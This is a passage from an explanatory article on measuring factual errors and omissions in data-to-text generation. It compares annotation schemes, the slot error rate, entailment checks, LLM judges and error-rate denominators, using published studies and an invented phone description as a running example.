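| Incorrect name (including places and days) | Monday for Wednesday | 105 |
| Incorrect word | "out-scored", of the team with fewer points | 80 |
| Context error | a Suns player "added" 15 points, as if for the Grizzlies | 19 |
| Not checkable | a player's average for the season so far | 6 |
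| Other | a last resort, for anything else | 3 |
| No majority for any category | | 21 |

A context error is literally true but misleading. The player in the example did score 15 points, but the previous sentence is about the Grizzlies, so a reader would assume he played for them.

The annotators were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. To qualify, they had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a text that Thomson and Reiter had already marked. Of the 18 people who took this test, ten made no effort, four tried but failed, and four passed. Three of those who passed annotated all 21 stories, and Thomson and Reiter merged their markings by majority opinion. Checking one story cost about $30 in pay and fees.

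The errors totalled 418, about 20 per story. The three systems are far weaker than current models, so that rate is out of date. Only 6 of the 418 errors (1.4%) were not checkable, which is a more lasting result.

The error counts don't show how often the systems went beyond their data, because the categories describe what needs correcting, not how a claim relates to the record. For example, one story says that a player has "combined for 37 points in the last two games". The input had no data on the previous game, so under a record-only standard this is an inserted fact. But the annotators could look up the real total, which was 33, so they marked an incorrect number. Likewise, a wrongly guessed opponent is marked as an incorrect name. The 289 number and name errors therefore include both contradicted values and inserted facts, and the totals don't show how many of each there are. The table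 also leaves out insertions that happened to be true.

The figure of six is uncertain because the annotators disagreed about most of these errors. All three chose "not checkable" for only one of the six. For the other five, two annotators chose it, while the third called the claim an incorrect number in three cases and marked nothing in two. Only one annotator chose "not checkable" for ten other errors. The category was also rare in the larger set of 60 stories that Thomson and Reiter gave to competitors in 2021, where it covered 37 of 1,214 errors (3%).

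Overall agreement on the type of error was much better, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of the kappa statistic for more than two annotators) of 0.79. But Thomson and Reiter calculated this after correcting markings that broke their guidelines. For example, if an annotator had labelled a wrong day of the week as an incorrect word, they changed the label to incorrect name. The annotators must have agreed less often before these corrections.

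Later work supports the total error count more than its breakdown. *The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study* (Thomson and Reiter, 2022) compared three rounds of annotation by the same three people. The average number of errors per story was consistent across rounds, but the counts for each system and each error type varied more.

### The marking with the fewest errors

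Annotators can often correct the same sentence in more than one way. Thomson and Reiter's example is "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds". In fact Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound, and another player, Solomon Hill, had 30 points and 6 rebounds. An annotator could mark both numbers as wrong, for two errors, or only the name, for one. The rule is to choose the marking with the fewest errors, so the annotator marks the name.

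The rule can't settle every case. An annotator could correct "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points" by changing either the player or the team, and either change counts as one error. In such cases, Thomson and Reiter used the choice made by the majority of annotators.

Badly garbled sentences are harder to label. One story credits a long list of statistics to "Dwyane Dragic" of the Toronto Raptors, a player who doesn't exist. Two annotators took the sentence to be about Goran Dragić, who played for the other team, and marked seven errors. The third took it to be about Lou Williams, who did play for the Raptors, and marked nine. The rule favours the first reading because it has fewer errors, but Thomson and colleagues admit that it is not clear which one is correct. They also note that annotators can't easily check every possible marking to find the one with the fewest errors.

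For a product description, the rule could hide errors. Suppose a text about the Arven 5 gave the display size, battery capacity and weight of the larger Arven 5 Pro. Changing the name would correct all three values, so they would count as one error under the rule. But the shop asked for a description of the Arven 5, and the customer reads three wrong specifications. When the record determines the subject of the text, counting three contradicted values makes more sense.

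### What the relation generation metric missed

Since careful annotation is expensive, Thomson and Reiter also used their results to test an automatic metric called relation generation, which *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* had introduced. A trained model extracts facts from the generated text, such as "Solomon Hill, points, 30", and the metric compares them with the input data.

Thomson and Reiter ran an extended version of the metric on the annotated stories. It detected 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors. Of the errors it reported, 57% of the number errors and 76% of the name errors matched ones the annotators had found. The matching was lenient, since Thomson and Reiter counted a match where the annotators had marked one wrong name and the metric reported several wrong numbers.

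The metric found no uncheckable claims because its design excludes them. The extraction model learns only from facts present in the input data, and it extracts only names and numbers. If a story describes what a player was worried about, the model has no matching type of fact to extract, so the claim doesn't affect the score. A similar model trained on phone records might extract the 6.4-inch display, but it would miss the titanium frame because the records have no field for it.

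The same limitation explains many of the missed numbers. The input gives each team's points by quarter, so a half-time score can be checked by adding the first two quarters. The metric can't do this, because it only works when the text and the data present a fact in the same form. It also can't check a player's total over two games when it has data for only one.

A high score on this metric is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Published scores had passed 90%, yet Thomson and Reiter's annotators found that each of the three systems averaged at least 15 errors per story. Newer methods also had trouble with uncheckable claims. Three of the four automatic methods in Thomson and Reiter's 2021 competition found no uncheckable claims. The fourth found half, but the annotators had given the same label to only 19% of the claims it flagged as uncheckable.

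### Records that are deliberately false

Besides disagreeing about claims the record doesn't settle, the two standards can give opposite answers about a claim it does settle if the record is wrong. Suppose the real Arven 5 has a 6.4-inch display, but an evaluator deliberately leaves 6.1 inches in the record.

| Claim in the text | Record-only | Real-world |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1-inch display | supported | false |
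| 6.4-inch display | contradicted | true |

Liu and colleagues give a similar case. A model reads a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering might call it correct.

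Evaluators create false records to test whether a model follows its input or its memory. Kochelka and colleagues did so with the Battle of White Mountain, and the GEM 2024 shared task also used counterfactual records. In an earlier experiment, *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, Axelsson and Skantze (2023) started with 70 sets of seven facts about people from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. To make a counterfactual version, they replaced the people, places and other entities with random ones of the same type. They kept dates in chronological order, so that fewer records would place a person's death before their birth. For a fictional version, they used names that GPT-3 had invented.

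They then asked GPT-3.5 to put each set into prose and labelled the results themselves, using a record-only standard.

| Record | Facts stated correctly (of 490) | Contradicted | Missing | Texts with an inserted fact (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| factual | 471 | 17 | 2 | 12 |
| counterfactual | 470 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| fictional | 468 | 9 | 13 | 9 |

The counterfactual records produced slightly fewer contradictions than the factual ones. They should have produced more if the model had been replacing false values with true ones from memory. The number of texts with an inserted fact did not differ significantly either. In all three conditions, the model often inserted the claim that the person was "survived by" a husband, wife, child or parent.

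Checking claims against the real world would not work in this experiment. The fictional records have no real-world facts to check against, and nearly all of the 470 facts that the model reported faithfully from the counterfactual records would count as errors.

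## How can an omission be labelled when there is no text to mark?

Axelsson and Skantze counted 23 missing facts across their three kinds of record, but they could not have highlighted any of them in the generated texts. Similarly, neither a person nor an LLM span annotator could highlight the missing weight of the Arven 5.

Evaluators can either mark each fact in the record that the text omits or score the whole text for completeness. Marking the record takes longer but shows which facts are missing. Most methods of either kind assume that the text should state every fact in the record, which suits a short specification sheet better than a page of basketball statistics.

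### Slot error rate

Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, measured errors with the slot error rate (SER):

SER = (added slots + missing slots + slots with a wrong value) / slots in the record

The Arven 5 has six slots, counting the name but not the empty wireless-charging field. The table compares a careful person's count with the count from a typical script, which searches the text for patterns that match known attributes.

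| Item | Person | Script |
|---|---|---|
| weight | missing | missing |
| colours | missing | missing |
| headphone jack | missing | missing |
| 6.4-inch display | wrong value | wrong value |
| no wireless charging | added | added |
| titanium frame | added | not counted |
| designers' pride | added | not counted |
| Slot error rate | 7/6 = 117% | 5/6 = 83% |

The person's rate exceeds 100% because a text can add any number of facts while the number of slots stays the same.

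The script's rate is lower because, like the relation generation metric, it checks only for attributes that appear in the records, so it misses the frame and the designers' pride. Dušek and Kasner found the same gap in a script for restaurant descriptions, which ignored the phrase "with full service". A description that stated all six slots correctly but added an invented titanium frame, sapphire screen and ten-year guarantee could get a perfect score of 0%.

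Dušek and colleagues applied a script of this kind to the E2E dataset, in which crowd workers had written descriptions of restaurants from short records. The workers often left attributes out or made some up, and by an earlier estimate up to 40% of the data has such a fault. The researchers cleaned the data by changing the records rather than the descriptions. If a description of the Cotto coffee shop didn't mention the price range, they removed the omission by deleting the price range from its record.

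They then trained two neural systems, TGen and SC-LSTM, on the original data and on the cleaned data. TGen writes several candidate texts and picks the one that appears to have the fewest slot errors. SC-LSTM has a learned gate that controls which slots it expresses. The figures below are percentages of the slots in the original test set.

| System | Training data | Added | Missing | Wrong value | SER |
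|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGen | original | 0.14 | 4.11 | 0.03 | 4.27 |
| TGen | cleaned | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| SC-LSTM | original | 2.79 | 18.90 | 9.79 | 31.51 |
| SC-LSTM | cleaned | 3.85 | 17.39 | 8.12 | 29.37 |

With the original training data, TGen left out about 29 slots for each one it added. The script's count of added facts is only a minimum, which could explain part of this difference. In a manual check of 100 of these outputs, the researchers found 22 missing slots and no added ones. This supports the script's result, although the researchers were also counting slots and may have passed over phrases like "with full service".

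Most of TGen's omissions seem to come from its training data. Correcting only the training records with missing slots cut its error rate from 4.27% to 0.53%, while correcting only those with added facts cut it to 3.09%. The result is therefore good evidence about small systems trained on incomplete descriptions, but not about LLMs.

The script made 2 mistakes in 400 texts generated by TGen, but it misread 39 of 200 human-written descriptions. In one of these, Cotto has "a price range of £20" where the record gives "less than £20", and the script treated the price as missing. LLM prose is probably closer to human prose in its variety, so a pattern-matching script would need much more work to handle it.

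### Two-way entailment

Dušek and Kasner's two-way check uses a natural language inference model instead of patterns. A check passes only if the model considers entailment the most probable of its three answers. For the sentence "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area", the model gave these probabilities:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Result |
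|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the sentence | Blue Spice is a pub | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | omission |
| the sentence | Blue Spice is located in the riverside | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | passes |
| both facts | the sentence | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | hallucination |

The text gets the combined label "omission+hallucination". Its confidence score is 0.04, the lowest of the three entailment probabilities.

To find omissions, the model tests each fact separately, so the evaluator learns which ones are missing. The reverse test takes the whole text at once and can't be split, so it produces a single verdict. For the Arven 5, a perfect model would identify the four omitted facts (display, weight, colours and headphone jack) but report only one hallucination for the one contradicted claim and three inserted ones.

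On restaurant descriptions, the method agreed with the slot script on 91.1% of texts using four labels (correct, omission, hallucination or both errors), and on 93.3% using only two (correct or faulty). On WebNLG, a more varied dataset of knowledge-graph facts, its accuracy against crowd workers' ratings was just over 75%. In some of these disagreements, the script or the crowd ratings were wrong. Dušek and Kasner re-examined 100 disagreements from each dataset and judged their own method correct in 45 restaurant cases and 42 WebNLG cases.

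A small set of expert labels gives a cleaner comparison. The entailment method chose the correct one of the four labels for 97.8% of TGen's texts, and the slot script did so for 99.5%. On human-written descriptions, the figures were 60.0% and 82.0%. The entailment method also wrongly rejected some reasonable paraphrases, such as "cheap" for a price below £20 and "adult-only" for a restaurant listed as not family-friendly.

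### Does a wrong value count once or twice?

The slot error rate counts the 6.4-inch display as one error, a wrong value. Two-way entailment counts it as two errors, because the text doesn't entail the correct size and the record doesn't entail the wrong one.

Suppose the record had only one field, the display size. "The Arven 5 has a 6.4-inch display" would get the label "omission+hallucination" if the size were wrong. So would "The Arven 5 has a titanium frame", which doesn't mention the display. An editor would want to know which had happened, because the first text needs a corrected number and the second needs the frame claim deleted and a sentence about the display added.

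The definition of an omission given earlier, T ⊭ f, has the same weakness. A finer rule splits it into two cases:

- f is misstated if T ⊨ ¬f
- f is missing if T ⊭ f and T ⊭ ¬f

If the data lists a 6.1-inch display and the text gives the size as 6.4 inches, the text contradicts the data, so the display size is misstated. The text gives no information about the weight, so the weight is missing. An evaluator can then report only missing facts as omissions and label misstated ones "contradicted".

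In principle, an inference model can apply this rule, because "misstated" corresponds to contradiction and "missing" to neutral. But Dušek and Kasner's model does not reliably tell the two apart. It assigned contradiction a probability of 0.87 for the missing pub, so the finer rule would label this omission as a wrong value.

Counting a wrong value as both a hallucination and an omission does little harm if the two counts are kept separate. A reader of the phone description has not learned the display size, so it should count as omitted when measuring how much of the record reached the reader. But adding the two counts together to get the number of errors would count the same mistake twice.

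### Marking omissions on the record

In *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems* (Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi, 2024), annotators marked omissions on the record's triples, and additions and repetitions on the generated text. The records came from WebNLG and had one to seven triples each. The texts came from three rule-based systems, ten neural systems trained for the task, and two LLMs not trained for it (GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B).

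The annotators marked the parts of a triple separately. This let them record that a text mentions a relation but not its value, which the slot error rate can't do. If a text left out the fact "ENAIRE, city, Madrid", they marked all three parts as omissions, so one missing fact could produce three marks.

The table gives the number of marks per triple in the record.

| Label | Rule-based | Trained neural | LLM |
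|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 0.137 | 0.224 | 0.195 |
| Addition | 0.182 | 0.206 | 0.305 |
| Repetition | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.005 |

The LLMs had the highest rate of additions, and the trained neural systems had the highest rate of omissions. Each system contributed 30 texts, so the LLM rates are based on only 60 texts from two models that are now old. Across all systems, omissions were about twice as frequent when a record contained properties absent from the WebNLG training data (0.301 per triple versus 0.144). Additions rose less, from 0.199 to 0.246.

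The study has no figure for inter-annotator agreement because each of the 15 annotators labelled a different set of 30 texts. But each set included two texts from every system, so an unusually strict annotator would have affected all systems about equally. The comparison between systems is therefore more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

The formal definition and the notes for annotators conflict on wrong values. The definition counts a fact as an omission only if no words in the text attempt to render it, which excludes wrong values. Under the notes, if the record has 31 December 2006 and the text has 31 July 2016, the annotator should mark an omission on the record and an addition on the text. A recruitment email for the study listed a fourth error type, "substitution", which could have covered such cases, but the final scheme doesn't include it.

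This matters for one of the study's main findings, that systems with more omissions also tended to have more additions (a correlation of 0.715). Huidrom and colleagues suggest that neural systems may compensate for missing content by adding something unexpected. A simpler explanation is that every wrong value counts as both an omission and an addition, so a system with many wrong values will score badly on both. The totals of 289 omissions and 306 additions don't show how many came in pairs from the same wrong value.

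### Separate scores for omissions and additions

The GEM 2024 shared task, a competition between data-to-text systems, used scores for whole texts. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) reports the human ratings for English and Spanish. Crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 7 on "No-Omissions" (all the information in the table is in the text), "No-Additions" (only information from the table is in the text), grammar and fluency.

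Each record had two to seven triples and came in factual, counterfactual and fictional versions, following Axelsson and Skantze's design. In a counterfactual record, for example, Lady Gaga might have Barack Obama's birth year. Raters were instructed to judge against the record alone.

Four LLMs rated the same texts with the same instructions. The table shows average scores for the six English systems that handled every dataset.

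| System | Method | No-Omissions: people | No-Omissions: LLMs | No-Additions: people | No-Additions: LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | LLM with retrieved examples | 5.89 | 6.85 | 5.66 | 6.80 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | rules and an LLM | 5.58 | 6.57 | 5.60 | 6.83 |
| RDFpyrealb | rules only | 5.57 | 6.78 | 5.24 | 6.73 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | fine-tuned LLM | 5.43 | 6.56 | 5.31 | 6.74 |
| OSU CompLing | fine-tuned LLM | 4.73 | 6.19 | 4.56 | 6.60 |
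| DCU-NLG-Small | rules and a small neural model | 4.47 | 5.46 | 4.31 | 5.92 |

False records lowered the human scores, and No-Additions fell further than No-Omissions. Averaged over the six systems, No-Additions was 5.34 for factual records, 4.95 for counterfactual ones and 5.05 for fictional ones, while No-Omissions was 5.39, 5.22 and 5.23. The drop probably reflects real errors by the neural systems. RDFpyrealb, which follows hand-written rules and has no memory of real people to interfere, scored nearly the same on all three kinds of record (5.27, 5.19 and 5.25 for No-Additions). Its scores should also have fallen if raters had simply disliked reading nonsense.

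Scoring additions and omissions separately was useful for a seventh system, which competed on only half of the datasets. On those, it had the highest human score for No-Additions (5.62) but came fifth of seven for No-Omissions (5.33), an example of the trade-off between inserting and omitting facts. Huidrom, Osuji and colleagues (2025), in *DCU-ADAPT-modPB at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text Task*, looked for the cause in their own system. A small model first ordered the triples, and GPT-4 then wrote the sentences. The small model had sometimes dropped triples, so GPT-4 never received them. The researchers didn't count how often this happened, and they could not have found it from the ratings alone, because a completeness score doesn't show which fact is missing or where it was lost.

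It's also hard to convert such a score into an error rate. In *Team SaarLST at the GEM’24 D2T Task*, Jobanputra and Demberg describe a "reliability gap" because even their winning system scored 5.89 out of 7 for No-Omissions, which implies that some texts left information out. Some surely did, but the average doesn't show how many. It could come from a few texts with many omissions, or from raters who habitually give 6 to texts with nothing missing.

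### How the LLM raters compared with people

The LLMs scored every system higher than people did and often gave the maximum score. They still ranked the systems in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.94 for both No-Omissions and No-Additions. For individual texts, the correlation with human scores was mostly between 0.4 and 0.5. LLM raters like these could help a developer choose between two systems, but their scores are weak evidence of whether a particular description omits something.

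The LLMs and people disagreed most about RDFpyrealb. The LLMs ranked it second for No-Omissions, close behind the winner, while people placed it level with DipInfo-UniTo. It also had the lowest human scores for grammar and fluency, and Sedoc and colleagues suggest that clumsy wording lowered people's ratings of its accuracy. If so, the human No-Omissions score partly measures style, and the LLMs may have judged this system more accurately.

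Neither group had a rule for wrong values. In the example printed with the LLM instructions, Marcus Aurelius is a student of Alexander of Cotiaeum in the record, but "supervised" Alexander in the text. A rater could lower the No-Omissions score because the text omits that he was Alexander's student, the No-Additions score because the record has nothing about supervising, or both. Human raters still agreed fairly well in English, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another agreement statistic on which 1 is perfect) of 0.64 for No-Omissions and 0.67 for No-Additions, though the organisers had already removed workers who agreed poorly with the rest.

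Medical research gives a reason to prefer a list of facts to an overall score when the rater is an LLM. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made flawed copies of clinical notes, each with one fact removed, added or altered, and asked LLM judges to score both versions. The judges gave the flawed copy the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, depending on the design of the judge, but 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was removed, where 50% is chance.

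Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, two versions of this procedure flagged only 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with an omission, and they wrongly flagged 2.7% and 6.2% of complete notes. *AbsenceBench* (2025) similarly found that models were much better at detecting removed passages when a placeholder marked each gap. A structured record already provides the list of facts that Fox and colleagues had to build, so the task should be easier for the Arven 5 than for a medical conversation.

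### When the text is meant to leave things out

All these methods need a different starting point when the writer is meant to select which facts to include. *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation* (González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues, 2022) studies weather descriptions for Galicia in Spain. Each record has 96 values, which give the state of the sky in 32 zones for the morning, afternoon and night, but the meteorologists' descriptions mention an average of 2.53 weather conditions.

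A slot-by-slot check might report more than 90 omissions in a good forecast. Some of those values would not actually be missing, because "showers in the west" can cover dozens of them at once. The rest would be missing for good reason, because nobody wants a forecast that lists every zone. González-Corbelle and colleagues therefore count missing information as an omission only if it is relevant, so the label depends on how "relevant" is defined.

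The evaluator has to choose R*, the facts that the text had to state. The choice depends on who will read the text and how long it can be. The missing headphone jack matters a great deal to someone who owns wired headphones and very little to anyone else. A 30-word advertisement can leave out the phone's weight, but a comparison of lightweight phones has to include it.

### Taking the required facts from the instructions

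The simplest source for R* is the instructions to the writer. The instruction assumed so far for the Arven 5 is to mention every field that has a value, so the annotator doesn't have to judge what belongs in R*. Without the words "that has a value", it would be unclear whether the text has to tell readers that wireless charging is unknown.

Many instructions don't specify exactly which facts to include. Niu and colleagues asked for an objective overview of 100 to 200 words, which leaves open whether it should mention a restaurant's wifi or parking. Their scheme has no label for omissions, and such a label would have been difficult to apply fairly.

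A fixed list can also be wrong for a particular text. Suppose the instructions require only the display, battery and weight, and the model recommends the Arven 5 to "music lovers" without mentioning that it has no headphone jack. The text covers everything required but leaves out the fact those readers most need. Whoever wrote the list couldn't have anticipated this, because the jack only became important once the text mentioned music.

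### Rating how important each fact is

Another approach is to give each fact a weight, so that a trivial omission counts for less than a serious one. If w(f) is the weight of fact f, then:

weighted omission rate = (total weight of omitted facts) / (total weight of all facts in R*)

Fox and colleagues grade facts as critical, supporting or peripheral. As an invented example, suppose these grades are worth 3, 2 and 1 points. A rater might give the Arven 5's display and battery 3 each, the colours and headphone jack 2 each, and the weight 1. The description leaves out the colours, the jack and the weight, so its omission rate is 5/11, or 45%. If all five facts counted equally, it would be 3/5, or 60%. A second rater who differed only in grading the jack as critical would get 6/12, or 50%.

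Those differences matter more if raters often disagree, and Fox and colleagues found that they may. When two leading LLMs graded the same clinical details, their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.177). Kappa rose to 0.662 with a written rubric that defined the grades, but the second round used a different pair of models and a different set of facts, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase. An independent clinician who later applied the rubric to 12 findings gave the same grade in 9 cases and was one grade away in the other 3.

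A rubric makes raters consistent, but it can't show that their priorities are right. The models graded facts as more serious with the rubric than without it, and Fox and colleagues disclose this wherever a result depends on severity. A phone shop that used a rubric would have to decide for itself whether a missing colour is "supporting" or "peripheral".

### Learning the required facts from human texts

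Evaluators can also let a human writer choose. They take a reference text for the same record and require every fact that it mentions. This handles selection without any rules, but it makes the result depend on the writer. For the Cotto coffee shop, Dušek and colleagues print four human descriptions of a seven-slot record:

| Fact in the record | Descriptions that state it (of 4) |
|---|---|
| name, coffee shop, low rating, near The Portland Arms | 4 |
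| English food | 3 |
| price less than £20 | 2 correctly, 1 as "£20" |
| riverside area | 2 correctly, 1 as "city centre" |

If a generated text leaves out the price, an evaluator would find an omission when comparing it with the first description, but none when comparing it with the third. If only the facts that all four writers mention were required, R* would shrink to four facts, and the price and the area would become optional.

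Reference texts also leave out facts. In the GEM 2024 ratings, human-written WebNLG texts scored 5.14 for No-Omissions, below five of the seven systems on the same records. Fox and colleagues checked 98 reference notes written by clinicians, from two public collections, against the conversations they summarise. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in the larger collection 56% of all discrepancies were missing facts. Some of those facts may have been reasonable to leave out, since a concise note doesn't repeat a whole conversation. But an evaluator who used these notes as the standard would not penalise a model for leaving out facts the clinician had forgotten.

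Using many reference texts reduces the influence of any one writer. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would reflect in the summary. For a new patient, the model selects the 100 sentences that most belong in a summary. An LLM then checks whether the generated summary covers each one, and those it doesn't cover become candidate omissions. This method separates importance from coverage and works for patients who have no reference summary.

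The size of R* depends heavily on what counts as "reflected". In Lin and colleagues' data, clinicians' summaries directly state only 5.9% of the sentences in the notes. Another 30.5% are indirectly related, meaning they support something in the summary but add a detail that it leaves out. Lin and colleagues count both groups as important, which makes the set about six times as large as the first group alone. Two clinicians didn't always agree on which sentences were direct, indirect or unrelated (weighted kappa 0.647).

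The same scale makes the coverage check lenient. The method reports only facts with no coverage at all, so if a text about the Arven 5 mentioned "two colours", the record's "black, blue" would count as indirectly covered and would not be reported. Dušek and Kasner's stricter test would report the colours as omitted.

Two clinicians reviewed the ten strongest candidates for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 candidates per summary as meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 when an LLM had judged importance without training on past summaries. Neither clinician confirmed the other candidates, about four in ten, so the method is better suited to listing possible omissions for a person to check than to counting errors on its own. The model also learns from what clinicians wrote, so if they regularly forget to mention something, it will tend to treat it as unimportant.

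## How often does each kind of error occur?

Most counts by error type cover only the faults that an annotator can mark in the text, which excludes omissions. Kasner and Dušek (2024) made such a count in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* for four language models and five kinds of record, including phone specifications.

Language models may have been trained on published test sets, so Kasner and Dušek collected new records between November 2023 and January 2024. They took weather data from OpenWeather, phone specifications from GSMArena, ice hockey results from RapidAPI, health statistics over time from Our World in Data, and facts about companies, countries, films and people from Wikidata. The test set had 100 records from each source.

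Every model received the same prompt, with instructions to write one brief paragraph containing only facts that could be derived from the data. In early trials, the models mentioned irrelevant fields such as identifiers and guessed at missing units. Kasner and Dušek therefore removed those fields and added the units, which probably prevented some errors.

One hundred crowdworkers each marked the errors in 20 texts. GPT-4 separately marked the same 2,000 texts and had to write a reason for each error before labelling it.

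### The four labels

The instructions explained the labels with a short invented description of the Nokia 3310. The record lists three colours (black, blue and grey) and a 320x240-pixel display.

| Label | Generated text | Why it is an error |
|---|---|---|
| incorrect | a 320x320 display | the record gives 320x240 |
| not checkable | produced in Finland | the record has no country of production |
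| misleading | available in black | suggests that there are no other colours |
| other | the data seem incomplete | irrelevant to a product description |

The label "incorrect" corresponds to contradicted facts and "not checkable" to inserted facts. Annotators had to check claims against the record alone and mark a claim as not checkable even if they thought it was probably true.

The "misleading" label is for statements that are not strictly false but give the reader a wrong idea. It is another option for "available in black" in the Arven 5 example, which a strict reader would call supported. In a second example, written for GPT-4, a text says a woman "used to be" a television actor, which wrongly suggests that she has died. Thomson and Reiter's "context error" covers similar cases.

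It is often unclear when to use this label. For example, Llama 2 wrote that the rain in a German town "will last for 3 hours". The human annotator marked this as not checkable, and GPT-4 marked it as misleading.

The scheme has no label for omissions, and GPT-4's instructions explicitly excluded them. GPT-4 still reported some omissions, and these were among the 137 of its 6,927 reports that matched no words in the text.

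### Results for the models of 2023

The table gives the average number of errors per text that the crowdworkers marked.

| Model | Incorrect | Not checkable | Misleading | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.57 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 3.18 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.03 | 1.12 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 3.85 |
| Zephyr 7B | 1.44 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 2.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 1.39 |

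These rates are out of date, since all four models are far weaker than current ones. The balance between the labels is more interesting, but it depends on who marked the texts. For every model, GPT-4 marked more facts as incorrect and fewer as uncheckable than the crowdworkers did. In Mistral's texts, the crowdworkers marked 1.8 incorrect facts for each uncheckable one, and GPT-4 marked 6.

For phone descriptions, the crowdworkers and GPT-4 disagreed about which error was more common. Averaged over the three open models (all except GPT-3.5), the crowdworkers marked 0.50 incorrect and 1.00 uncheckable facts per description, while GPT-4 marked 2.07 incorrect and 0.75 uncheckable. Some of GPT-4's marks look wrong. For example, it labelled "5-inch" as incorrect in one model's description of a phone, although the other three models all described the same phone as having a 5.0-inch display. The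 human counts are therefore probably more reliable for phone descriptions.

### The mix depends on the record

The next table averages the crowdworkers' marks over the three open models. A token is a word or a piece of one.

| Text | Incorrect | Not checkable | All errors | Length in tokens | Not checkable per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | 4.71 | 1.90 | 7.66 | 164 | 1.2 |
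| Chart caption | 1.80 | 0.49 | 2.65 | 79 | 0.6 |
| Hockey report | 1.28 | 0.84 | 2.34 | 80 | 1.1 |
| Phone description | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.86 | 126 | 0.8 |
| Wikidata description | 0.11 | 1.01 | 1.50 | 46 | 2.2 |

Kasner and Dušek put the weather forecasts at more than eight errors each, which lies between the crowdworkers' 7.66 and GPT-4's 9.09.

In the Wikidata descriptions, inserted facts outnumbered contradicted ones by about nine to one. Kasner and Dušek suggest that models tend to add information when the input is simple. The rates per 100 tokens fit this explanation better than the counts per text, because the Wikidata descriptions had the most insertions per 100 tokens. The forecasts came from long, complicated records and had nearly twice as many insertions per text as the Wikidata descriptions, but they were also more than three times as long.

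Even so, the mix of errors depended more on contradictions than on insertions. Contradictions per text varied by a factor of more than 40 across the five kinds of record, and insertions by a factor of about 4. A model can copy most Wikidata facts straight into a sentence, but to write a forecast it has to summarise days of readings. Most Wikidata errors were insertions largely because the model had few chances to contradict the record. The same explanation fits the phone records, which are long but easy to copy from.

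Memorized training data may also contribute. It could have included facts about a company or a phone, but not about the weather in January 2024. When Llama 2 described Driven Brands, an American car-services company, it added a list of the company's brands, such as Maaco and Meineke. But Zephyr's description of the same company added that businesses provide goods or services for money, which takes no special knowledge.

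The five kinds of record differ in length, format and familiarity, so this comparison can't separate their effects. A better test would give a model the same phone record at several lengths and count the insertions each time.

### Errors per what?

An error rate also depends on its denominator. The description of the Arven 5 has 31 words and five claims, four of them faulty. That is 80% of the claims, or 12.9 faulty claims per 100 words. If the model had added 69 words containing 15 correct claims, the rates would fall to 20% and 4 per 100 words, although the description would still contain four faulty claims.

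| Measure | Original text | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per text | 4 | 4 |
| Errors per 100 words | 12.9 | 4 |
| Share of claims with an error | 80% | 20% |
| Share of texts with any error | 100% | 100% |

The longer text is much more reliable sentence by sentence, but a shop would still have four mistakes to correct before publishing it.

The choice of denominator changes the ranking of Kasner and Dušek's models:

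| Model | Errors per text | Errors per 100 tokens | Texts with any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.18 | 3.8 | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.85 | 3.4 | 81.2% |
| Zephyr 7B | 2.58 | 2.6 | 75.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.39 | 1.6 | 60.6% |

Mistral made the most errors per text, but Llama 2 did worse than Mistral on the other two measures. Mistral wrote longer texts, which gave it more chances to make mistakes.

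Which type of error is more common can also depend on whether we count errors or the texts that contain them. Llama 2 made more incorrect claims than uncheckable ones (1.57 against 1.25 per text), but more of its texts contained an uncheckable claim (57.4%) than an incorrect one (53.2%). Its incorrect claims were concentrated in fewer texts, since a single bad forecast can have half a dozen wrong numbers.

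The same bunching appears in the totals. If errors fell on texts at random, with an average of m per text, the share of texts with at least one error would be 1 − e^(−m). Mistral averaged 3.85 errors per text, so 98% of its texts should have had at least one. Only 81% did, so the errors were concentrated in fewer texts, partly because weather forecasts had so many.

The share of texts with at least one error is also a poor way to compare models when errors are common. Llama 2 averaged 7.24 errors per forecast and Zephyr 5.73, but 90% of each model's forecasts had at least one.

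The share of faulty claims is probably the fairest measure when texts differ in how many claims they contain, but it requires dividing every text into claims, which Kasner and Dušek did not do. Wang and colleagues' measure, errors per triple, adjusts for the length of the record but not for the length of the text.

### What the annotators agreed on

A second crowdworker annotated 100 of the texts. Kasner and Dušek then calculated correlations at three levels. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation.

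| What they compared | Two people | People and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
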